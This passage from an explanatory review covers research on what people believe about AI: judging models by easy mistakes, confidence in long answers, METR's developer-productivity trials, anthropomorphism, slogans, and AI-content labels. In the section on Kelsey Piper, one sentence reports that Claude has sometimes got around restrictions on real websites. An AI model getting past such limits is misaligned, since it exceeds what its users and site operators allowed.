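People would be less likely to make this kind of error if they expected AI to be good at some things and bad at closely related ones. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants instead expected an AI's different abilities to be closely linked, even after seeing evidence against it. They also overestimated how well AI would do compared with themselves. These results may be compatible with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most answers change no beliefs, since a single answer may be too little evidence to change a general impression.

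People who expect abilities to go together will take a mistake on an easy question as a sign that an AI will do badly on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies. Papenmeier and colleagues found that people thought a predictive model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as "easy" than on those described as "difficult" or "impossible". Raux and Dreyfuss similarly found that people gave lower estimates of accuracy after an error on an easy task than after one on a hard task.

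People make similar judgments when they rate AI that could be used for safety. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants watched an AI try to highlight everyone near a railway track in a series of images. They took about 30 points off its rating when it missed people who were barely visible, and about 12 more when the missed people were easy for a human to see. They rated an AI that found all 15 people in a scene no higher than one that found the only person there, because many participants started with full marks and subtracted points for mistakes.

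An apparent mistake may also make people less willing to take the AI's next piece of advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated how likely something was, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their estimate. Sometimes the AI disagreed with a participant who was at least 90% sure, and the participant barely changed their estimate. On the next task after such a case, participants revised their estimates 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But these cases were concentrated among people who rarely revised their estimates anyway, so the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

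Judging an AI harshly for an easy mistake makes sense only if such mistakes predict failure on harder tasks. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested this in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as rearranging a schedule. The researchers asked people how hard the tasks seemed and used the answers to estimate the percentage of people who would fail each question.

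Models did worse on questions that people found harder, so people's sense of difficulty is a useful guide to what AI will get right. But the models also got some very easy questions wrong, even when they could solve very hard ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. The clearest exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on questions of low to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add numbers with 50 or more digits but may fail on "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed on "3913 + 92 =".

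A mistake on an easy task is some evidence that a model is weak, but it doesn't show that the model can't do hard tasks. A model that succeeds on a hard task may still fail on an easy one, and users who assume it won't may not check its answers to easy questions.

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct. People often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they would have considered easy. They were reliable only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. Newer models' errors were also harder to notice. When early models failed, they often gave no usable answer, while later ones usually gave a plausible wrong one.

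These error rates don't apply to current AI. Zhou and colleagues tested only models from 2023 or earlier and excluded models that use outside tools or work through problems in steps, as leading products now do. In a companion document, they collected dozens of similar failures by later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these individual examples don't show how common the failures were. Chatbots still make mistakes on questions that look easy. In the Which? test, ChatGPT accepted the wrong allowance for a British savings account, and in October 2026 Full Fact found chatbots presenting old figures as current.

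### Long and confident answers

People who can't check an answer have to judge it by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 Americans 40 answers each from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2 answered difficult multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Few participants knew enough to judge the answers independently.

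The researchers compared people's confidence with the model's. For a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to the option it chose. For a trivia question, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Chatbot users normally don't see these probabilities.

The first of the study's two measures was calibration. The researchers sorted the confidence ratings into bands and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were correct. The calibration error is the sum over all bands of (*n*/*N*) × |confidence − accuracy|, where *n* is the number of ratings in the band and *N* is the total number of ratings. If people feel 90% sure and are right 60% of the time, the error is 30 percentage points.

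The second was how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This is measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities therefore held useful information about which answers were wrong, but most of it did not reach the reader.

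People were also less well calibrated than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only 55% and 50% of the multiple-choice questions right, so someone with a fair idea of how these models usually performed could have been too optimistic about this set. The choice of questions does not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

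To find out what made people confident, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated certainty (sure, somewhat sure and not sure) with three lengths. For a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the shortest version was only "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", while longer ones explained why the carts would have the same velocity. The median length was nine words for explanations without any reasoning, 24 to 34 for short ones and 64 to 115 for long ones, depending on the model.

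Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging which answers were right. AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word ones, a difference too small to show that either length helped more. People were also more confident in answers that sounded surer. This is reasonable if the wording reflects how likely an answer is to be correct, but ordinary explanations conveyed the models' uncertainty poorly. In an analysis of only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers better but did not answer the questions more accurately themselves.

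The models in this experiment are old, but the effect of length depends on readers, so it may persist even as models' error rates change. Users can look things up, but Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to do so on the trivia questions, so the results apply best when people accept an answer without checking it.

### How much time AI saves on simple tasks

People may also be wrong about whether AI is worth using for a task it can do. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 2,691 participants in total. The tasks took less than five minutes and included adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake and writing a thank-you message. Participants who used AI had GPT-4o in a chat window on the same page.

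In the first experiment, people who only read the tasks said they would use AI for 33% of them, while another group that had to do the tasks chose to use it for 47%. The gap was wider for the easiest tasks, with 20% predicted and 38% actual use. Because the predictions and the behavior came from different groups, the result shows that people used AI more than similar people expected to, but not that individuals misreported their own use.

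Part of the gap may exist because the researchers counted anyone who sent the chatbot a single message as using AI, including people who were just curious or wanted to check an answer they already had. The chatbot was also right below the answer box, which probably made it more tempting than it seemed to people answering a hypothetical question.

The second experiment measured time. As in the first, one group made predictions and another did the tasks, and the researchers chose at random who had to use AI.

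| Average per task | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted fairly accurately how long the tasks would take without help, but with AI, the tasks took twice as long as people expected. The measured saving from AI, 7.5 seconds, was not statistically significant. On the easiest tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower, because they had to write a request and read the reply. Writing the request took 48.7 seconds on average, even though 41% of the requests were copied straight from the instructions.

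Participants predicted that help from another, highly intelligent participant would save only about 11 seconds, less than they expected AI to save. They seem to have pictured AI answering almost immediately and forgotten the time they would spend on their own part of the work. The experiment doesn't show that AI is slow on longer tasks, where writing a request is a smaller share of the work.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

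The clearest evidence that experienced workers can misjudge AI's effect on their own work comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organization that tests AI capabilities. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on the large open-source projects in the study for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours on average. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

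| Who made the estimate | Estimated effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Economics experts | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would take the developers 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but they believed afterwards that it had taken about 80. The developers had recorded the time they spent on each task themselves, so their overall impression contradicted their own figures. They did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way.

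The margin of error was wide, from 2% to 39% longer, and the researchers did not claim that the result applied to other developers or later models. They examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown. Many of those were specific to the setting, in which expert developers worked on large, mature projects they already knew well.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, and unlike the first, it suggested that AI saved time. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new recruits, though both margins of error included no effect. METR considers the figures unreliable and probably underestimates of the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks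 they did not want to do without it, so the tasks on which AI helped most were the most likely to be missing.

The developers' belief that AI made them faster was wrong on average in early 2025, but a similar belief was probably right a year later. The second trial doesn't show whether developers' estimates of the speedup had become more accurate.

Developers seem to have some idea of which tasks AI will speed up most, though they can still exaggerate how much it helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the second trial, estimated that AI made developers 6% faster overall, but 12% faster on tasks they had predicted it would shorten substantially.

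Workers still report large gains from AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers and academics, from February to April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR suspects that people use AI for extra tasks that would not have been worth doing without it, such as building a dashboard for data that didn't need one. People can do those tasks much faster without producing much more value.

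Respondents also estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first METR trial was finding that it slowed developers down. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed. But of the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions, METR could see the published work of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who were enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to take part.

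### What short experiments can show about lasting beliefs

Most of these experiments were short. Half of Vafa and colleagues' participants finished in 12 minutes or less, and they judged an unnamed model they could not question. Their first estimates may have been guesses made on the spot, as some answers to the survey question about databases probably were. Short experiments are good at showing what causes a change in belief. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations while keeping the questions the same, and found that extra length made people more confident. But their experiments could not show whether people would still trust long answers after a month of finding mistakes in them.

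In the third experiment by Yu and colleagues, participants who had to do two tasks with AI then chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for those who had done the first two alone. The group that started with AI was also less likely to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do without it. Yu and colleagues warn that this could create a cycle in which using AI makes people overrate it and use it more. But it is hard to draw conclusions about habits from a single session. Yu and colleagues measured the effect within minutes, and acknowledge that people may simply have continued with the method they had just used. Participants also had little at stake, whereas someone who wastes time on AI at work every day has more reason to notice.

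The first METR trial is better evidence that a mistaken belief can last, because the developers were doing real work that mattered to them. They estimated before the tasks that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the study that it had saved them 20%, although their own records showed that they had lost time. But the trial had 16 developers, and the tools they used have since improved. METR hopes to survey the same respondents again, which would show how their estimates change over time, but not whether they become more accurate without new trials of the same people's work.

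## Why mistaken beliefs form and last

Unlike the developers in METR's first trial, most people never record how well AI serves them, so they have even less to correct a wrong impression. More than one of the proposed causes of mistaken beliefs may apply to the same person. Researchers have run randomized experiments mainly on the effects of messages about AI that people read and watch. The evidence that people who know little about AI find it magical is mostly correlational. The effects of outdated free versions, unnoticed successes and slogans are plausible, but nobody seems to have tested them directly.

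### Free and early versions

Many people may be judging AI by a product that has since changed. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who held senior posts at OpenAI and Tesla, argued this on X in April 2026, according to Axios' *The three realities of AI*. He thinks many people tried the free version of ChatGPT the year before and let it shape their opinion too much. They remember invented facts and videos of the voice assistant failing simple questions, and have never watched a paid coding agent work on a program for an hour.

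Karpathy thought that paying for AI would not always change someone's impression of it. Progress has been fastest in programming, mathematics and research, partly because computers can check answers in these fields and developers can use the results in training. These uses also earn AI companies the most money. Someone who mostly wants advice or help with emails sees much smaller improvements.

OpenAI's error rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ, so a person who gave up on ChatGPT before GPT-5 came out may hold a belief that was accurate for the version they used.

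Experts disagree about how much free users miss. In an article carried by the Texas television station KVIA, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni compared free AI to an eager but inexperienced intern and paid AI to a seasoned one. James Landay of Stanford University saw no big difference, partly because companies keep moving advanced features into the free versions. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), said at least 90% of users don't pay. Evans also thought OpenAI wanted advertising revenue partly to give those users its latest models. If they get those models, Karpathy's explanation will apply to fewer people.

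None of this shows that free users hold less accurate beliefs. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*, a 2026 survey of more than 2,000 Americans, found that people with employer-paid subscriptions were far more likely than free users to use AI for work. But that finding is about use rather than beliefs, and people who already think AI is useful are more likely to get a subscription. The same problem affects a report by Anthropic, cited by Axios, that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. A better test would give paid accounts to a random half of a group of free users, then ask everyone a month later which tasks the best models can do. Even paid tools don't guarantee accurate beliefs, as the first METR trial showed.

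Seymour and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a system's weaknesses early on later underestimated its performance. But poor first impressions can fade. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), 12 teams worked with an AI in a role that a person filled in other teams. After the first session, participants rated the AI as less helpful and a poorer leader than people in the same role, but its ratings and their trust in it rose over the next two sessions. Those participants were required to come back, whereas someone who dislikes a chatbot after one try can stop using it and never see it improve.

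Bad experiences don't always produce distrust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant with a record of unhelpful advice still persuaded people 61% of the time in the final round. Participants were less sure of their own answers in that round, which probably made them easier to persuade.

### Successes that nobody notices

People who believe that AI writing is clumsy may find that their experience always confirms it. Suppose a reader sees 100 texts written by AI, recognizes the 15 that are clumsy, and takes the other 85 for human writing. The reader remembers only the 15 and concludes that AI text is easy to spot, with no way of knowing about the 85 they missed.

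Learning that AI wrote a few of the 85 texts that were not obvious would help. If the reader finds out about a share *r* of them, the proportion of known AI texts that were obvious becomes 15 / (15 + 85*r*). That proportion falls from 100% to 64% when *r* is 10%, and to 26% when *r* is 50%. Better AI would not correct the belief by itself. If only five texts in 100 were clumsy, the reader would still remember only obvious ones, and might conclude from seeing so few that people had stopped using AI.

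A reader who assumes that AI wrote everything clumsy and people wrote everything else will also make mistaken accusations. If the reader sees 100 texts by people and 25 are clumsy, wrongly attributing those 25 to AI adds to the reader's errors.

| | What the reader met | What the reader believes |
|---|---|---|
| Texts by AI | 100, of which 15 were clumsy | 40, all clumsy |
| Texts by people | 100, of which 25 were clumsy | 160, none clumsy |

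In this example people write clumsily more often than AI does, yet the reader's experience seems to prove the opposite.

The numbers are invented, but the detection experiments showed people making both kinds of error. In some of the studies that Ramos reviewed, evaluators also rated AI-written documents as better than human ones while believing that humans had written them. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found a similar pattern with pictures: people tended to attribute the works they liked to human artists, whoever had made them. *Beauty Is Human* also notes that common advice on spotting AI images tells people to look for defects such as odd hands and garbled text. Someone who follows that advice will miss the AI images that don't have those defects.

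Nobody seems to have measured whether people's beliefs about AI come from such a lopsided record. The Quinnipiac poll suggests that the record can't be the whole explanation, because Gen Z as a group was confident of spotting fake videos even though many of its members knew they had shared one by mistake. However, the poll doesn't show whether the confident people were the same ones who had been fooled.

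### News, advertising and viral failures

Secondhand accounts of AI also leave out ordinary successes. The news covers a chatbot that fails a children's riddle or solves a famous problem, but not one that correctly converts a recipe to metric units. Morris argues that traditional and social media favor extreme and negative accounts, so moderate views get little attention. One of Morris's examples is a 2023 statement, signed by many scientists and executives, that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Some signers may have meant only that the risk was above zero, but headlines implied that extinction might be near.

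Silly failures may have a particularly strong effect, since people judge a system more harshly for errors on easy tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* predicted this because such mistakes are more surprising. Surprise presumably also leads people to share videos of these mistakes, so the most widely shared failures may also be the ones that viewers weigh most heavily.

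News and social media probably matter most to people who have not used AI themselves. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) argues this, citing psychological research in which people rely on stereotypes when they know little about an individual. In Pew's February 2026 survey, about half of American adults did not use chatbots. But users tell stories about AI too. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) suggests that public discussion of language models may reflect personal experience more than earlier discussion of technologies such as nanotechnology did. It also cites research in which Americans generally saw AI as warm and competent, and increasingly so over time. That would be surprising if frightening or mocking stories were the main influence on public opinion.

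Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* that reading about AI can change people's views. As part of a larger experiment, 97 Americans answered questions before and after reading excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought less well of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The data on society were about 147,000 times more probable if readers' views had changed than if they had not, and the data on safety testing were 37 times more probable (these ratios are called Bayes factors).

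Readers' overall views about AI replacing human work stayed about the same after they read the articles. The evidence on whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive, although loss of control is a central theme of writing about catastrophic risk. The finding on safety testing is less secure than it looks because the researchers asked different questions about it before and after the reading, whereas they asked the question about society in the same words both times.

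The experiment was a single session of about 40 minutes, and it measured opinions on whether AI is good for society, which a test can't prove wrong. It shows that articles can change attitudes quickly, but not that the new attitudes last or that news coverage gives people false beliefs about what AI can do. Testing for either would require following people's reading for months and asking them to predict AI's performance along the way.

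### Describing AI as if it were human

Chatbots write in the first person, and companies give some of them human names. People may therefore expect a chatbot to have other human traits, such as intentions, a memory of past conversations, and skills that go together as they do in a person. Researchers have tested one part of this explanation fairly well, by studying whether the way others describe AI changes what people believe about it.

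Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, made three videos of under five minutes each, with the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions with agency and intentions. In November 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of computing to watch one of the videos or none. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

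| Average rating | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Overall human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers drew conclusions beyond what they had heard. The machine and tool videos did not change these beliefs. Even after the companion video, people rated emotional capacities low, at 2.15 on average. Some of the change may have made people's beliefs more accurate, because a language model does know things and do computations in an ordinary sense.

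Believing that AI has a mind turned out to be different from trusting its answers. Viewers of the tool video trusted the models' output most (4.77), and viewers of the companion video trusted it least (4.31). Watching any of the videos also raised people's confidence in their ratings from 4.47 to 4.95, although viewers and non-viewers gave about the same ratings on average. A short explainer can therefore make people surer of their beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate.

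In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, and the companion video had the same effect. They also had participants answer eight difficult factual questions with help from an imaginary assistant called Theta, whose answers were often wrong or contradicted themselves. Working briefly with Theta weakened the video's effect. Participants who watched the companion video and then worked with Theta rated cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had only watched the video.

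The videos had little effect on how often people followed Theta's answers. All four groups gave the same answer as Theta about three-quarters of the time. Viewers of the machine video followed 57% of self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% among participants overall. This didn't mean they were better at avoiding errors, because the researchers had made self-contradictory answers correct as often as consistent ones.

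Critics of AI coverage often object to saying that a model "thinks" or "hallucinates". Hou and colleagues tested this objection in the main part of their experiment, with 718 of their 815 participants. They prepared two versions of excerpts from published articles, seven or eight pages in all. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Some participants read about language models and others about systems that recommend films and products.

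Human-like wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues compared 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people will lose control of it, and whether it will match human doctors and teachers. When they combined the two kinds of technology, the data favored no difference on 12 outcomes and were inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the data gave weak evidence of an effect on the teacher question and were inconclusive on five outcomes.

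The two experiments changed different things, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Chen and colleagues' companion video made a claim about what language models are, while Hou and colleagues kept the claims the same and changed the wording. Hou and colleagues also didn't ask about mental capacities, where Chen and colleagues found their effect. Together, the results suggest that what a message says about AI matters more than whether it uses verbs like "think". Human-like wording could still have a small effect that builds up over years of reading, which neither experiment could detect.

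Neither team tested how AI products present AI, though people see this far more often than explanatory videos. Lin cites user studies in which human-like interface features changed how accurate and risky people judged a system to be. Those studies are probably more relevant to everyday beliefs than the experiments on articles.

### Slogans without their context

Like "stochastic parrots," other phrases about AI have lost their original arguments. Lin points out that "a blurry JPEG of the Web" began as an analogy with file compression, and that "bullshit generators" relied on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of the word, speech that is indifferent to the truth. People who repeat these phrases without the arguments can easily mistake them for complete explanations. Such slogans are easy to remember and sound technical enough to discourage questions.

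In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper criticized statements about AI that are technically true but misleading. Piper called them "highbrow misinformation", a term the philosopher Joseph Heath used for claims about climate change that are rarely strictly false but leave educated readers misinformed. Piper's main example is the statement that AI only predicts the next word. To show what a pure text predictor does, Piper asked the base version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, who was president in 1880. It continued the sentence with an invented passage about a president who resigned under fire. A current chatbot answers the question because developers have trained it further to follow instructions.

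One reader replied that every language model is still a next-token predictor and that later training only shifts its predictions. This correctly describes how a chatbot produces text, and Piper goes too far in calling it false. Piper admits that GPT-2 was a weak model, so the comparison partly shows the difference between a small old system and a large new one. The slogan misleads because people conclude from it that a system that predicts words can't write working software or prove a theorem. That has to be tested, and AI systems have now done both.

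Piper advises expecting Claude to do what a very smart, very motivated human would do on almost any computer task. This rule has problems too. Another reader asked whether Piper would give Claude a credit card to book flights and hotels, which is a fair question because Claude has in some cases gotten around restrictions on real websites.

Fewer Americans in the Searchlight poll chose the word-guessing answer than the database one, which suggests that slogans such as "just autocomplete" have had limited reach. That slogan may matter more among journalists, academics and others who read essays about AI, which would fit Piper's term.

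Knowing how a model generates text doesn't seem to make people dismissive. The machine video presented language models only as engineered systems, though not through a slogan. Its viewers felt more positively about the models than people who watched no video (4.98 against 4.48) and were more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted. An experiment could test the slogans directly by showing people "it's just autocomplete" with or without the original argument, then asking them to predict which tasks a model could do.

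### AI as magic

Most people expect those who know more about AI to be keener to use it, as 64% to 74% of respondents did in four polls. All 36 senior executives asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it.

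Their explanation is that people who don't know how AI works are more willing to use it because it seems magical to them and inspires awe. AI now performs tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing a love poem or judging whether a joke is funny. A person who knows about training data and pattern matching can see how a program might do this without feelings or a sense of humor.

In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not using it) to 5 (submitting its work unchanged). On average, students who answered ten more questions correctly gave ratings about half a point lower. Although 42% of participants failed a check on whether they had followed the instructions, excluding them did not change the conclusion.

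The strongest support for the explanation comes from a study of 1,006 people. Those who knew less about AI were more willing to have it, rather than a person, do tasks that seemed to need distinctly human qualities, while those who knew more were more willing to give it the other tasks. General enthusiasm for technology would not predict that reversal. But the researchers randomized only the tasks, not people's knowledge, so something else associated with low AI knowledge could be responsible.

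The pattern may also be weaker for chatbots than for other AI products. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalyzed the one study in which Tully and colleagues measured past use of real products. For tools such as image generators and health apps, the predicted probability that a person had never used one rose from 50% among people with very low scores to 82% among those with very high scores. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it rose only from 27% to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. The link for writing assistants was clearer when Inouzhe Valdes used the original study's statistical controls, so the result for chatbots is uncertain. The reanalysis doesn't affect the other six studies, which measured receptivity in different ways.

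People can find AI magical without overrating it. Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI thought it less capable and feared it more, yet were still more receptive to it. Similarly, in the Quinnipiac poll, people who knew hardly anything about AI were especially likely to distrust its information. The theory explains why someone might welcome a technology they misunderstand, but not why people think a chatbot looks up its answers or writes clumsily.

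Companies have a reason to leave people mystified. Tully and colleagues, who work in marketing, suggest that firms may do better by targeting customers who know less about AI and stressing how magical their products seem. They warn that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal. The loss of appeal may be small, since people who watched Chen and colleagues' machine video, which explained how language models work, felt more positive than people who saw no explanation. The two results are hard to compare, though, because Chen and colleagues asked about feelings and confidence, not about handing over particular tasks.

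### When skepticism is not a mistake

Doubt about AI can be a sensible response to a product that changes every few months and fails in unexpected places, though some of these explanations treat it as an error that needs a cause. A person who got a wrong answer in March can't easily find out whether the model they use in June has the same weakness, and Full Fact found that chatbots' answers to the same question could change from day to day. Under those conditions, it is reasonable to check everything or to use AI only where a mistake would be harmless.

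Some skeptics also have good evidence about their own work. One reader who disagreed with Piper had used a Claude model to add a major feature to a program, spent a long time tracking down subtle bugs and judged that the model had saved no time. That fits the first METR trial's result. Evans thinks that when OpenAI describes a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them, it is avoiding admitting that many people have no daily use for the product. If Evans is right, someone who says AI is not much use to them is correct.

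Caution about AI differs from a misconception because it involves no claim that a test could contradict. "I check whatever it tells me" describes a policy, which can't be false, whereas "It can't write a working program" is a wrong prediction. Polls that ask how much people trust AI don't distinguish the two. Asking people how often they expect a named system to succeed at a named task, and how sure they are, would be more informative.

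Morris adds that judging AI fairly requires a realistic comparison. A diagnostic system that makes mistakes may still make fewer than doctors do, so rejecting it for being imperfect applies a standard that no doctor could meet. But patients may also care whether the mistakes are predictable. Morris also observes that AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. Its mistakes may therefore be harder to predict, which gives patients a reason to be warier of a machine than of a doctor with the same error rate.

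Other objections concern values. Axios describes a group of "resisters" who understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. Learning more about what AI can do might not change their minds. Tully and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI generally thought it more capable and more ethical, and feared it less, but were less willing than people who knew less to let it do tasks that seemed to call for human qualities.

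## How the beliefs change trust and checking

What people believe about AI affects how they treat the things it produces, and sometimes how they treat things it didn't produce. Researchers isolate the effect of believing "AI wrote this" by giving everyone the same text and changing only the named author. Any difference in reactions must then come from the belief, not the writing. The results matter for policy because the European Union and China both require source labels, which are notices that AI made a piece of content.

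### The same text with a different author

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favor of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

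The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, whatever the label. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (margin of error −1.73 to +1.96 points), so any effect of the label was probably smaller than about a fifth of the message's total effect. Ratings of the message's accuracy and people's willingness to share it did not differ reliably either.

Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. But 31% of those who saw no label also thought AI had written the message, so the two groups' beliefs overlapped. The human label gives a clearer comparison, which suggests that the AI label may carry a small penalty. Among people who believed the label they saw, the AI label raised support by 1.82 points less than the human label did, a difference just short of statistical significance. Older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label, by 3.13 points.

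*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports much the same for conversations. A chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among people who saw the European Union's label for AI-generated content. The label made little difference even though 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. People talking to a chatbot probably already know that it is AI, so a label adds little. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its influence.

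Readers can also find a text less accurate and still be persuaded by it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, asked 3,861 British adults to read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The page looked like BBC News, and for half the readers it ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated the report. Readers who saw the notice rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were slightly less interested in the policy. But they supported the policy just as much as the other readers, and were no more worried about online misinformation. They had already read the article's arguments when they saw the notice.

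Half of the British participants first read a short explanation of what generative AI is and how news organizations use it. The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by about 0.08 points among these participants, compared with about 0.24 among the others. The researchers suggest that part of the penalty comes from unfamiliarity with AI rather than a firm belief that it is inaccurate.

In a Chinese experiment, labeling posts as AI-generated made people worse at telling true posts from false ones. The 433 participants rated short posts about food safety and disease, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Half were true and half were based on debunked rumors. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility ratings of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and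 raised those of false posts.

The Chinese researchers suggest that people see machines as objective, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, but also as cold, which hurts a good explanation. A simpler possibility is that the notice only made readers less sure of their own judgment. The researchers had chosen true posts that people found credible and false ones that people found doubtful, so this uncertainty would have lowered the high ratings and raised the low ones.

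*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* is a weaker test of the belief's effect, because it compared two different texts without telling students who wrote them. The 129 Chinese students rated the logic of two passages on the same subject, one by the chatbot Wenxin Yiyan and one by a student. About nine in ten correctly guessed which was the AI's, and on average they rated it lower. Among those who had not attended a lecture on logical argument beforehand, the AI's passage scored 3.56 out of 5 and the student's 4.20.

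The researchers conclude that people judge AI writing by what they already think of AI's logic, but the students may simply have preferred one passage to the other. In a follow-up survey, opinions of AI's logic did predict the ratings, though participants seem to have given those opinions after reading the passages. The published averages, as labeled, also seem to conflict with the conclusion, because people who preferred the AI passage thought slightly less of AI's logic (3.46 out of 6) than those who preferred the student's (3.76). A more useful finding is that students who preferred the AI passage praised its evidence in their comments, and that evidence included studies the chatbot had invented.

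### Why the labels have different effects

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Labels seem to most consistently reduce trust in whoever used the AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that that person had used AI, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Opinions of a policy depend more on arguments, which readers can weigh for themselves. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a study in which readers found labeled news articles less trustworthy even though they judged them accurate and fair.

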